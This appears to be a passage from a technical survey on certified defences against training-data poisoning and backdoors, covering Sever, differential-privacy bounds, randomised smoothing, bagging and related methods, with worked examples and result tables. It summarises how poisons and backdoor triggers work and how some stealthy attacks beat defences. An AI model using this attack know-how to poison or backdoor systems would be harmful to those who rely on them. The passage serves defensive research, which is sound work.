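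But such poisons also raise the variance in their own direction, from 1 to about 24 when there are 784 entries. A robust estimator finds directions with too much variance and removes the examples furthest out along them. To shift the average by δ, the poisons must lie about δ/α away from it, which adds roughly δ²/α to the variance. If the estimator allows an extra variance of σ², the attacker can shift the average by no more than about σ√α. For α = 3% this is 0.17σ, however many dimensions there are.

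Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, applied this idea to model training. Their method looks at gradients, where the gradient of an example is a list of numbers showing how its loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Poisons can influence the trained model substantially only if their gradients are large and point in similar directions. Sever repeats four steps:

1. It trains a model on the remaining examples.
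2. It calculates every example's gradient and subtracts the average gradient.
3. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. It removes some of the examples that lie furthest out in that direction, unless the variance is already low enough to stop.

Sever needs no separate clean dataset, and its theorem covers an attacker who can inspect the data and replace a share α of the examples with anything. The theorem assumes that, for any parameters, the gradients of the examples the attacker left alone have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and an average within σ√α of the average over the true distribution. The defender also has to supply σ. Under these conditions, Sever has at least a 90% chance of finding parameters at which the gradient of the true expected loss is at most of the order of σ√α, plus a small allowance for imperfect training. For a convex loss, the expected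 loss is then close to the lowest possible.

The defender no longer needs a set of examples known to be clean, but the clean examples in the mixed set must meet these conditions. The defender cannot directly confirm this, since nobody knows which examples are untouched. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that the variance condition appeared to hold on the datasets they used, but note that real data often vary strongly in a few directions.

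The theorem also gives no usable number for a particular dataset, because "of the order of" leaves a constant unspecified. For example, the result for the hinge loss limits the excess loss to roughly α^¼, which is 0.32 for 1% poison even if the constant is 1. That result also assumes that few inputs lie near any dividing plane, and it needs about d/α examples. For Enron, with around 5,000 words, that would be 500,000 emails, but the training set has 4,137.

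In experiments, Sever did much better than this suggests. The researchers attacked it on Enron with 96 variants of the algorithm from Koh and colleagues. With 1% poison, Sever's error never exceeded 7.4%, while the worst-case errors of the other filters ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% poison, a few attacks raised Sever's error to as much as 13.5%. Sever had missed some poisoned points because the first model classified them correctly, which gave them a gradient of zero. It could detect them only after other poisoned points had been removed. A third round of filtering reduced the error under those attacks to 7.4% or less.

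That is a good result, but it is evidence about known attacks, not a certificate. The experiments used a simplified Sever that removes a fixed share of examples in a fixed number of rounds, whereas the theorem requires a random cut-off and a stopping rule. The researchers also added the third round after seeing which attacks succeeded.

Defences did less well against later attacks on regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed poisons that stay close to the clean data and tested them against Sever and two other robust methods on four datasets, including loan rates and house prices. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences did worse than no defence. Those attacks were the least harmful to an undefended model, so the defences themselves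 caused part of the harm. In one constructed example, a method called TRIM, which keeps the examples that the model fits best, discarded several genuine examples and none of the poisons.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind the provable methods usually don't hold when attackers try to avoid detection. They add that most of the defences require the defender to know in advance what share of the data is poisoned, and that a wrong estimate can make the model worse even when nobody has attacked it.

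## How does differential privacy limit what a given number of poisons can do?

Differential privacy is a property of some randomised training methods that limits how much any single training example can affect the resulting model. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. If a hospital's model would have come out much the same without one patient's record, nobody can learn much about that patient from the model. The same property limits how much harm a poisoned example can do. Because the limit applies to every example, this defence, unlike filtering, does not require the defender to tell poisons from clean data.

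### The definition

A randomised learner can produce a different model each time it trains on the same data. Write M(D) for the random model it produces from a training set D. The learner is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set A of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ.

Suppose A contains every model that would let a particular junk email through, and the learner produces such a model with probability 2%. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, changing one training example can raise that probability to at most 2.2%. If ε is 1, the limit is 5.4%, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. A nonzero δ, such as 0.00001, is a small amount by which the probability may exceed the limit.

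### How a learner becomes private

Output perturbation trains a model and then adds random noise to its parameters. If changing one example can move a parameter by at most 0.2, the defender adds noise whose probability density falls by a factor of e^ε for every 0.2 of distance from zero. Changing one example then shifts the centre of the noise by at most 0.2, so the density at any value changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires. The average size of this noise is 0.2/ε. At ε = 0.1 that is 2, or ten times the largest effect one example can have.

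Objective perturbation adds the noise before training. The defender draws a random vector b and adds ⟨b, θ⟩, its inner product with the model parameters θ, to the objective that training minimises. This pulls the parameters in a random direction.

Both methods suit convex losses, because the defender can calculate how far one example can move the best parameters. Neural networks offer no useful limit of that kind, so developers limit each example's influence at every training step instead. The standard method is called DP-SGD, and each step works as follows:

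1. The learner draws a random batch, including each training example with a small fixed probability.
2. It calculates the gradient of every example in the batch.
3. It clips the gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise from a bell curve, and adjusts the parameters accordingly.

However extreme a poison is, it can add only one clipped gradient to each step's noisy sum. Privacy loss accumulates over the steps, so ε is larger for a whole training run than for one step. Gaussian noise also makes δ greater than zero.

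### From one poison to many

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derived a limit on poisoning from this definition. Their attacker knows the training data and the learner, but not the noise the learner will draw, and may alter, insert or delete up to r examples. They give every model a cost, which is lower the closer the model is to what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants ten sick patients classified as healthy, the cost could be the model's loss on those patients with the label "healthy". Since the model is random, the attacker tries to reduce the expected cost J(D), the average over all the models the learner might produce from D.

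For a cost that is never negative, and with δ = 0, the proof has three steps:

1. Choose any threshold t. The models that cost more than t form a set, so the definition applies to them. The probability of a cost above t under D is at most e^ε times the probability under D′.
2. Plot the probability of exceeding t against t. The area under this curve equals the expected cost. The inequality holds at every t, so it also holds for the area, and J(D) ≤ e^ε J(D′). One changed example can therefore bring the expected cost down to e^(−ε) times its original value, but no lower.
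3. Changing r examples amounts to making r single changes in a row. Each multiplies the expected cost by at least e^(−ε), so the cost after r poisons is at least e^(−rε) J(D).

Privacy researchers call this extension from one example to r examples group privacy. To cut the expected cost by a factor of τ, an attacker therefore needs at least ln(τ)/ε poisons. For τ = 10, that is 24 poisons at ε = 0.1 and 3 at ε = 1.

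The argument also works in the other direction, so r poisons can multiply the average test loss by at most e^(rε). Like the 2017 bound, this is a distributional guarantee, but it requires neither a convex loss nor a filter. However, the bound grows exponentially with the number of poisons. A 3% budget on MNIST-1-7, the set of handwritten ones and sevens, is 390 images. At ε = 0.1, the bound for 390 poisons is a factor of e³⁹, or about 10¹⁷, which offers no protection. To keep the factor to 2, the defender would need an ε of about 0.0018.

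### Why δ weakens the guarantee

If δ is above zero, the inequality in the first step of the proof has an extra δ at every threshold. Ma and colleagues therefore have to assume that the cost cannot exceed some maximum, c_max. The area under the curve then changes by at most an extra δ × c_max, and the result for one poison becomes

J(D′) ≥ e^(−ε) (J(D) − δ × c_max).

When δ is above 0, each poison can remove a small fixed amount from the cost as well as a percentage, and enough of these subtractions bring the lower bound to zero. Take a cost between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, with ε = 0.1. If δ is 0, 40 poisons cannot push the expected cost below 0.009, and no number of poisons can push it to zero. The bound reaches zero at 40 poisons if δ is 0.001, and at 86 if δ is 0.00001.

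### Certifying a single prediction

A defender can use the same inequality to certify one input. Let p₁ be the probability that a newly trained model gives the input its most likely label, and p₂ the probability that it gives the runner-up. The models that predict a given label form a set, so with δ = 0, r poisons can reduce p₁ to no less than e^(−rε) p₁ and raise p₂ to no more than e^(rε) p₂. The most likely label stays the same as long as the reduced p₁ is still larger than the raised p₂, which is true if

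r < ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε).

With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 14.5, so the certified radius is 14. At ε = 1 the radius is 1, and once ε exceeds about 1.45 the formula cannot certify the prediction against even one poison.

This certificate covers the most likely label over many training runs, not the answer of any single model. The defender has to estimate p₁ and p₂ by training many models, and the number of models limits the radius. If 50 models all predict the same label, the defender can be 99.9% sure only that p₁ is at least 0.87, which leaves up to 0.13 for p₂. At ε = 0.1 the radius is then 9, and a larger radius would require more models.

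### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners to see how much of the theoretical damage they could cause in practice. Their attack chooses which training examples to change, then adjusts them gradually in the direction that reduces the attacker's expected cost. The most effective version first works out an attack on all the examples at once, with a penalty for large changes, then targets the examples that this attack changed most.

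One attack targeted a private classifier with ε = 0.1, trained on the records of 310 orthopaedic patients to recognise abnormal spines. The attacker could alter up to 100 records and wanted the model to classify a cluster of ten abnormal patients as normal. The attack succeeded against both output and objective perturbation, in the sense that the average loss on the attacker's labels fell below 0.69, the value for a fifty-fifty guess. This is consistent with the theorem, which at ε = 0.1 allows 100 poisons to reduce that loss by a factor of up to 22,000.

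The other dataset contained 1,598 red wines, and a private regression model with ε = 1 learned to predict their quality. The attacker wanted a high score for one of the worst wines. Altering 100 wines, or 6.3% of the data, reduced the cost substantially. For that many changes, the theorem allows the cost to fall by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so it offers practically no protection.

The attacks never did as much damage as the theorem allowed. In a test on 317 artificial data points with ε = 0.1, the attacker wanted the model to learn particular parameters. Changing 10 points left the attacker's expected cost at 3.43, and changing all 317 left it at 1.20, although the theorem allowed almost zero. Ma and colleagues suggest that better attacks may exist, or that the bound is loose because it uses only the privacy property and does not account for how the particular learner works. The noise probably explains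 part of the gap in this test, because it scatters the parameters around the attacker's target whatever the data contain. When the researchers raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, the attack came closer to the bound.

### Useful noise, empty proofs

Clipping and noise can also reduce the damage from poisoning when ε is too large for a useful proof. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites several experiments in which this happened, including work by Hong and others that used unmodified DP-SGD as a defence.

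Developers of private neural networks often accept an ε of several units, because a smaller one would reduce accuracy too much. At ε = 8, the theorem allows a single poison to change the attack cost by a factor of about 3,000. To certify a prediction against one poison with the formula above, p₁ would have to be nine million times p₂. At such settings, the only evidence that DP-SGD resists poisoning therefore comes from tests against known attacks. Stronger privacy settings have also failed to certify predictions against many poisons. In one comparison with a defence based on random sampling, a privacy-based certificate covered no predictions at 100 poisons.

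### Better accounting for r poisons

The e^(rε) formula overestimates the joint effect of many poisons when the learner trains on small random batches. Suppose the training set has 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and each batch contains 128 images on average. About 77% of batches then contain no poison, and only 0.2% contain three or more.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, used this random sampling to calculate the effect of r changes more directly, and reported certified radii more than twice as large as earlier ones. But *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* identifies an error in their proof. They assumed that r changed examples could move the sum of the clipped gradients no further than one could, but r examples can move it r times as far. The 2023 figures are therefore not reliable as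 they stand.

The 2026 paper corrects the bound and then improves on it. The corrected version still treats a batch with one poison as if it contained all r of them. The improved version uses the probability of each possible number of poisons in a batch and analyses insertions and deletions separately. It also uses the learner's privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, instead of a single (ε, δ) pair.

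Part of the improvement is visible in the earlier example with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05. The definition also applies to the set of models that do not predict the top label. Training produces such a model with probability 0.1, which r poisons can raise to at most 0.1 × e^(rε), so the top label keeps a probability of at least 1 − 0.1 × e^(rε). For moderate r this is higher than the earlier lower bound of 0.9 × e^(−rε), and the certified radius rises from 14 to 18 without any change to the training.

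In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new analysis gave higher certified accuracy than the corrected older one. All the models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Pretraining helps a private learner stay accurate, but the certificate covers only the later training, so poisons in ImageNet would be outside the threat model. The defender also has to train many models and check r + 1 combinations of insertions and deletions for a budget of r.

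These certificates all use limits that hold for every possible training set, including ones very different from the defender's. *Abstract Gradient Training*, which also covers privacy, instead calculates limits for a particular training run.

### Malicious users in federated learning

In federated learning, many users train a shared model on their own devices and send updates, but not their data, to a central server. A malicious user can poison thousands of examples at once or tamper with the update directly. A certificate that covers only a given number of poisoned examples is therefore of little use against such a user.

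Xie and colleagues solve this with user-level privacy, in which D and D′ differ by everything that one user contributes. The server clips each user's whole update, adds up the clipped updates and adds noise. The formulas stay the same, but r now counts malicious users. With user-level ε = 0.1 and the probabilities from the earlier example, 14 users could submit anything they like without changing the most likely label. The proof assumes that the server is honest, since the server does the clipping and adds the noise.

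They also analyse privacy for individual examples, where each user clips gradients and adds noise during local training. A changed example affects only one user's data, so when users train this way for several steps between updates, the shared model's ε is the largest ε of any single user. This protects against poisoned examples on honest users' devices, but not against users who ignore the procedure, because they can leave out the clipping.

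In experiments with images and tweets, stronger privacy always improved the guaranteed limit on the attacker's success, but the certificates for single predictions were best at moderate privacy. More noise reduces ε, which increases the radius, but it also makes the model less certain, which reduces the radius by bringing p₁ and p₂ closer together. For example, if halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 also changed p₁ from 0.9 to 0.5 and p₂ from 0.05 to 0.3, the radius would fall from 14 to 5. The certificates also covered fewer malicious users when data differed a lot between honest users, because the shared model was then less accurate to begin with.

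Unlike Ma and colleagues, they found that real attacks often came close to the theoretical limit on success when there were few malicious users or the attack was strong. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) is a more recent paper on backdoor attacks on private federated learning.

### Offline reinforcement learning and the cost in performance

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from recordings of earlier behaviour, such as games someone else has played. *COPA* (2022) gave the first certificates against general poisoning in this setting, using a vote among policies trained on separate parts of the data. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) used differential privacy instead.

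They certify both the agent's action in a particular situation and its expected total score. For the action, they compare the votes of 50 privately trained policies in the same way as with p₁ and p₂. For the score, they use the inequality of Ma and colleagues, with the score in place of the attack cost. Because the score is an average, this second certificate also works in games with chance or a continuous range of actions, where *COPA* does not.

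The table shows results for DQN, a standard learning algorithm, on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout. The radius is the average number of recorded games that an attacker could corrupt without changing the agent's action. There were 976 recorded games of Freeway and 3,648 of Breakout, and each set contained about two million moves.

| Training | Freeway score | Freeway radius | Breakout score | Breakout radius |
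|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 20.1 | none | 385.4 | none |
| Private, low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Private, medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Private, high noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| *COPA* | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |

With medium noise, the private agents scored about as well as those trained with *COPA*. Their average radius was almost six times as large in Freeway but only slightly larger in Breakout. The certificate for total score guarantees that a Freeway agent keeps at least half its expected score if an attacker corrupts up to 7.17% of the recordings, or 70 games. In Breakout, the same guarantee holds for up to 2.05%, or about 75 games.

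These radii depend heavily on the method of privacy accounting. The figures in the table use Rényi differential privacy, a variant that limits a kind of average of the probability ratios and tracks privacy better over many training steps. With ordinary (ε, δ) privacy and the same low noise, the average radius for individual moves in Freeway fell from 128.1 to 0.3. The paper cites *Enhancing the Antidote* for its guarantee but does not specify which bound it uses for r changes, so the 2026 correction may reduce these radii too.

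The loss in performance varied widely. In Freeway, even low noise reduced the DQN agent's score by 16%, but going from low to high noise tripled the radius and lowered the score by only another 0.9 points. In Breakout, the loss grew from 5% with low noise to 30% with high noise. For agents that control a simulated running robot, it ranged from 6% to 14%. The loss also depended on the learning algorithm. With an alternative called C51, high noise reduced the Breakout score from 389.3 to 102.7, a loss of 74%.

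## How does random noise or random sampling of the training data yield a certificate?

Differentially private training adds noise to the learning algorithm. A defender can instead randomise the training data, train many models on the randomised versions and take the label that most of them predict. The learning algorithm does not need to change, because the proof requires only that a few poisoned examples barely change which randomised datasets are likely.

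### From noisy test images to noisy training sets

Randomised smoothing began as a defence against attackers who alter a test image slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The defender adds random noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. Early versions borrowed their proof from differential privacy. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee for noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most likely label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change to the image can alter the result as long as its length is below

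(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the limit is 0.64. If pixels range from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one pixel by just under 0.64, or each of a hundred pixels by just under 0.064, without changing the label.

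Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, pointed out that smoothing can be applied to more than a trained classifier. They smoothed the whole process of training a model and then classifying one test input. Because the training set is part of that function's input, the defender can add noise to it and obtain a pointwise certificate against poisoning.

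### Why a large majority survives

The defender can measure the vote on the training set it has, but needs to know the worst vote possible on a slightly different one. In the smallest case, the training set is a single email labelled "spam". The defender flips this label with probability 0.4 before training, so there are two possible training sets after the noise is added.

| Label used in training | Probability with the original label | Probability if the attacker flips the label |
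|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Legitimate | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose that, with the original label, the trained model marks a certain test email as spam with probability 0.9. (Training is itself random, so the same training label can lead to either answer.) The defender knows nothing else about the model and has to assume the worst case, in which as many "spam" answers as possible come from the first outcome, which the attack makes less likely. That outcome has probability 0.6, so it can account for at most 0.6 of the 0.9. At least 0.3 must come from the second outcome, which has probability 0.4, so the model answers "spam" in at least three quarters of those cases. The attack swaps the two outcomes' probabilities, so the probability of "spam" is then at least 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.85, and "spam" remains the majority answer.

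A majority of 0.6 might not survive, because it could come entirely from the first outcome and fall to 0.4. Only a majority above two thirds is certain to survive.

The same reasoning works for any number of outcomes. The defender sorts them by how much rarer the attack makes them and assumes that the winning label gets its votes from the top of the list down. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, implies that no model with the same p₁ can lose more votes than this. The defender can certify nothing if the distributions before and after the attack do not overlap at all, but if they overlap heavily, most outcomes remain about as likely as before and a label with a large majority keeps its majority.

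### Random label flips

Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out this idea for attackers who can only flip labels. The defender flips each training label with probability q. Suppose there are two classes and the winning label has probability p. If two training sets differ in r labels, their noisy versions have a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, of r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q). A general smoothing theorem then certifies the prediction against r flips if

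r ≤ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

At q = 0.4, a majority of 90% gives a radius of 6 flips and a majority of 99% gives 19. A slower calculation, which compares the outcomes directly as in the email example, certifies about twice as many flips.

So much noise also destroys most of the information in the labels. With q = 0.1 the models can learn more, but each flip by the attacker shifts the distribution much further, and even a 99% majority does not certify against one flip. Certifying against 100 flips at q = 0.1 would require the losing label to have a probability below about 10⁻¹⁵³, which is too small for any defender to establish by training models and counting votes.

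The solution was to use a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels,

s = Σ wᵢyᵢ,

where each yᵢ is 0 or 1, and the classifier predicts label 1 if s is at least ½. The weights wᵢ depend on the training inputs and the test input but not on the labels, so flipping labels requires no retraining. Since the flips are independent, the Chernoff inequality limits the probability that the sum ends up on the wrong side of ½. For every t > 0,

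P(s ≤ ½) ≤ e^(t/2) × E[e^(−t·w₁y₁)] × … × E[e^(−t·wₙyₙ)],

where E stands for the average over the random flip. A computer searches for the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. The result is an upper limit on the losing label's probability, not its exact value, so the certificate errs on the safe side. It involves no sampling and therefore has no chance of failure.

On Dogfish, the set of 1,800 dog and fish images, the best results came from q = 0.0001. By the formula above, the losing label's probability must then be below about 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ for a radius of 100 flips, and more than half of the test images met this condition. The table shows certified accuracy at 100 flips on four datasets, each with the best noise level tested.

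| Dataset | Training examples | Certified accuracy at 100 flips | Accuracy of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 89.2% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 62.3% | 10% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 53.9% | 50% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 51.7% | 50% |

At 100 flips, the certified accuracy on IMDB and Dogfish is barely better than that of a classifier that always gives the same answer, which no poison can change. With fewer flips, the defence made a large difference on Dogfish. A simple attack changed an undefended model's answer on more than 99% of test images with at most 23 flips per image, while the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy against 23 flips was 81.3%.

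The certificate assumes that the training inputs are genuine. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that it also covers clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters the images but not the labels, because an altered image with its old label is equivalent to a mislabelled image. But the proof would compare the poisoned model with one trained on the altered images with corrected labels, rather than on the original images, and altering the images changes the weights wᵢ.

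On CIFAR-10, label smoothing certified half the test images against 175 label flips, less than half the number that Levine and Feizi's deterministic partitions reached in the same year. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) regard partition-based voting as the state of the art and note that its voters can be neural networks, whereas label smoothing works only with linear classifiers. They also use smoothed linear classifiers as voters in such an ensemble. The smoothing certificate then gives a lower limit on how many flips an attacker needs to change each vote, where earlier partition certificates assumed that one was enough.

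### Noise on the training images

To certify against backdoors, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, added noise to the training inputs instead of the labels. Their attacker adds a pattern δᵢ to each of r training images and later puts the trigger on a test image. The defender adds bell-curve noise to every pixel of every training image, trains a model and repeats this up to 1,000 times. The prediction is certified if

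√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The right-hand side is the same as for a single noisy test image, but the left-hand side now combines the changes to all the training images.

The certificate guarantees that a test image with the trigger on it gets the same label as it would have if the training images had contained no patterns. The trigger might still change the label that a clean model gives the image. The guarantee also compares two training sets with the same labels, so it does not cover the effect of relabelling the poisoned images, which the attacker also does in the attack that Weber and colleagues describe.

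The radius is tiny because every altered image counts towards the same total. If 1,000 models all agree, the defender can be 99.9% sure that p₁ is at least 0.993, which limits the right-hand side to about 2.46σ. The experiments on MNIST used σ = 0.5, so the radius was at most 1.23. Turning one black pixel white in one training image is a change of length 1, which is within the limit, but doing the same in two images gives √2, or about 1.41, which exceeds it. Adding a white square of three by three pixels to a black background in a single image is a change of length 3. More noise would raise the limit but also make the digits harder to recognise.

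Weber and colleagues therefore tested patterns with a length of only 0.1. A pattern of that length can change a single pixel by a tenth of the range from black to white. Spread evenly over an MNIST image, it changes each pixel by less than one step on the 256-shade scale. The training sets were also very small, because the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on 0.1% of the data, or 60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10.

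Certified accuracy on test images whose triggers had fooled an undefended model was 23% to 24% on MNIST and just over 24% on CIFAR-10. The smoothed models classified about 40% of these images correctly, counting both certified and uncertified predictions. A filter based on clusters in a network's internal activity did better on MNIST and worse on CIFAR-10, but it provides no guarantee.

Weber and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate p₁ and p₂ exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. These classifiers reached a certified accuracy of 33% to 42% on a table of email statistics but less than 2% on images.

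### Random subsamples

Noise methods limit the total size of the attacker's changes, and a completely new image uses up that limit very quickly. Sampling avoids this problem because it only matters whether a random subsample contains a poisoned example, however strange that example is.

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this to certify bagging, a voting method from 1996. The defender trains many base models, each on m examples drawn at random from the n training examples. The examples are drawn with replacement, so the same one can come up more than once. The ensemble returns the label that most base models predict.

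Suppose the attacker replaces r examples. A subsample avoids all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^m. Subsamples of this kind are just as likely as before the attack and lead to the same votes. In the worst case, every other subsample used to vote for the winning label and now votes for the runner-up. The winner then loses a share of 1 − (1 − r/n)^m and the runner-up gains the same share, so the prediction is safe if

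p₁ − p₂ > 2 × (1 − (1 − r/n)^m).

Solving for the largest whole number r gives the certified radius,

⌈n(1 − (1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2)^(1/m)) − 1⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up.

For n = 60,000, m = 100 and p₁ − p₂ = 0.93, the radius is 374, or 0.62% of the training set. With 374 poisons, 46.5% of the subsamples contain at least one. If all their votes moved from the top class to the runner-up, the lead of 93 percentage points would shrink almost to zero but stay positive.

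The radius depends strongly on m. With subsamples of 1,000 examples instead of 100, the same lead would certify only 37 poisons. Smaller subsamples are less likely to contain a poison, but base models trained on them are less accurate and may agree less often. Jia and colleagues used 30 examples by default for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, whose images are harder to classify. They raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably by letting the base models use features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, assuming that network was not poisoned.

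The radius also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. With the same lead of 0.93 and m = 100, it is 395 if the attacker can only insert examples and 1,574 if the attacker can only delete them. Jia and colleagues count a replacement as one change rather than two, which makes it the most damaging kind of change. Their general certificate covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements, and it gave practically the same results as the formula for replacements.

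### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p₁ and p₂ exactly for a neural network, since there are 60,000¹⁰⁰ possible subsamples. Jia and colleagues estimated them with the Monte Carlo method, training 1,000 base models on random subsamples and counting their predictions. They then used the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to obtain safe limits from counts, to calculate a lower limit for p₁ and an upper limit for p₂.

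Such limits can be wrong if the sample happens to be unrepresentative. Jia and colleagues allowed at most a 0.1% chance that any of the certificates for 10,000 test images was too large. They divided this 0.1% among all the images and all ten labels, which leaves a one in a hundred million chance of error for each limit. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the defender can then conclude only that p₁ is at least 0.982, so the radius cannot exceed 393 when m = 100. An infinite number of unanimous models would raise this maximum only to 414.

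The failure probability also covers only a fixed number of predictions. Once a system in continuous use has made that many, the defender needs a new set of models to certify any more.

Jia and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger one from the vote shares alone. For any number of poisons above the radius, there is a learning algorithm with the same p₁ and p₂, and a poisoned training set, for which the winner loses its lead. But the algorithm in their proof is artificial, because it changes its answer whenever a subsample contains a poison. A real neural network often gives the same answer with one bad image among a hundred, so a defender who analyses the actual base models may be able to certify a larger radius.

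### The comparison on handwritten digits

On the full MNIST dataset, with 1,000 base models and m = 100, bagging had a certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 poisons. Jia and colleagues report that the earlier methods based on privacy, label noise and input noise all scored 0 at that number, even though they were tested on the easier MNIST-1-7, which contains only ones and sevens.

The direct comparison took place on MNIST-1-7, with m = 50 and no data augmentation (the practice of adding slightly shifted or rotated copies of the images). At 50 poisons bagging scored 96.95% and its rivals 0. The rivals' scores follow largely from how their certificates work:

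- For the privacy method, Jia and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and the bound on average accuracy by Ma, Zhu and Hsu. Fifty poisons multiply that bound by about e⁻¹⁵, so it is practically zero for any model.
- They did not run label noise and input noise separately. An attacker who can replace whole images changes both labels and pixels, and once extended to that threat model, the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues becomes identical to one by Wang and others that randomly flips pixel values and labels. That method, which is not RAB, certifies a number of changed values. An image has 784 pixels and a label, so certifying one replaced image takes 785 of them, and 50 images take 39,250.

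The comparison is fair for an attacker who can replace whole images, and it shows that bagging is much better suited to that threat. It is not evidence against label smoothing when an attacker can change only the labels. On the same images of ones and sevens, Rosenfeld and colleagues certified 89.2% of the test set against 100 flipped labels.

Bagging was also faster, because each base model trained on 50 images instead of 13,007. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022), Chen, Li and colleagues later calculated how many predictions a single attack on bagging can change at once. They also proposed hash bagging, which replaces the random draws with a fixed rule.

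### Combining sampling with noise

The bagging certificate does not cover backdoors, because a trigger on the test image affects every base model, including those trained on no poisoned examples. A noise-based certificate can cover the trigger, but its radius is too small when it has to cover the whole training set. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with noise. The defender draws a subsample, then randomly changes some of the pixel values in it and in the test image.

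The noise now has to hide only the poisons that enter the subsample. If 0.5% of the training set is poisoned and m = 150, that is 0.75 poisons on average. To find the worst case, the defender groups the possible outcomes by the number of poisons drawn and by how much closer the noisy data are to the clean version than to the poisoned one. Poisoning changes the probability of every outcome in a group by the same factor, so the defender can apply the Neyman–Pearson argument to whole groups at a time. The defender can also leave out subsamples with many poisons. In this example, leaving out those with more than six loses about 0.00001 in probability and makes the calculation roughly 600 times faster. On MNIST, this shortcut reduced the preparation time from 85 hours to two.

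BagFlip worked best against small changes. When the attacker could change one pixel in each of 600 MNIST training images (1% of the set), BagFlip certified 46% of the test images and plain bagging certified none. When the attacker could replace about 160 whole images, plain bagging certified 85% and BagFlip 75%, because BagFlip's added noise made the base models less accurate.

In a backdoor test on images of the digits 0 and 1, the attacker could change one pixel in 1.5% of the training images and one in the test image. BagFlip certified 96.5% of the test images, and RAB certified none. But BagFlip's radius against backdoors was almost zero on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and on the malware detection dataset EMBER. So random sampling and noise gave useful backdoor certificates only for fairly easy tasks and very small triggers.

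### Denoising the training images

Much of the accuracy lost to smoothing comes from training on noisy images. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) tried to recover some of it with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from images. The defender adds noise to all the training images, cleans them with the diffusion model and trains a classifier on the result. The same smoothing proof applies, because the classifier still depends on the original images only through their noisy versions.

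They trained 10,000 models on CIFAR-10, which took 1.7 days on one graphics processor. Accuracy without an attack ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot. As with RAB, the certificate holds only if the combined change to all the training images stays within a limit. It does not cover triggers on test images.

In practice, the defence stopped attacks far larger than those it can certify. One attack on a pretrained model succeeded every time without a defence and never after light denoising, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. Protecting models trained from scratch lowered accuracy much more. Reducing the success rate of an attack called Witches' Brew from 65% to 3% cut accuracy from 92% to 72%. These tests used far fewer models than a certificate requires.

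The attacks altered up to 500 images, each by a length of up to 3.48, which gives a combined length of up to 78. Even if 10,000 models agreed unanimously at the strongest noise level, σ = 1, the certified radius would be only about 3.

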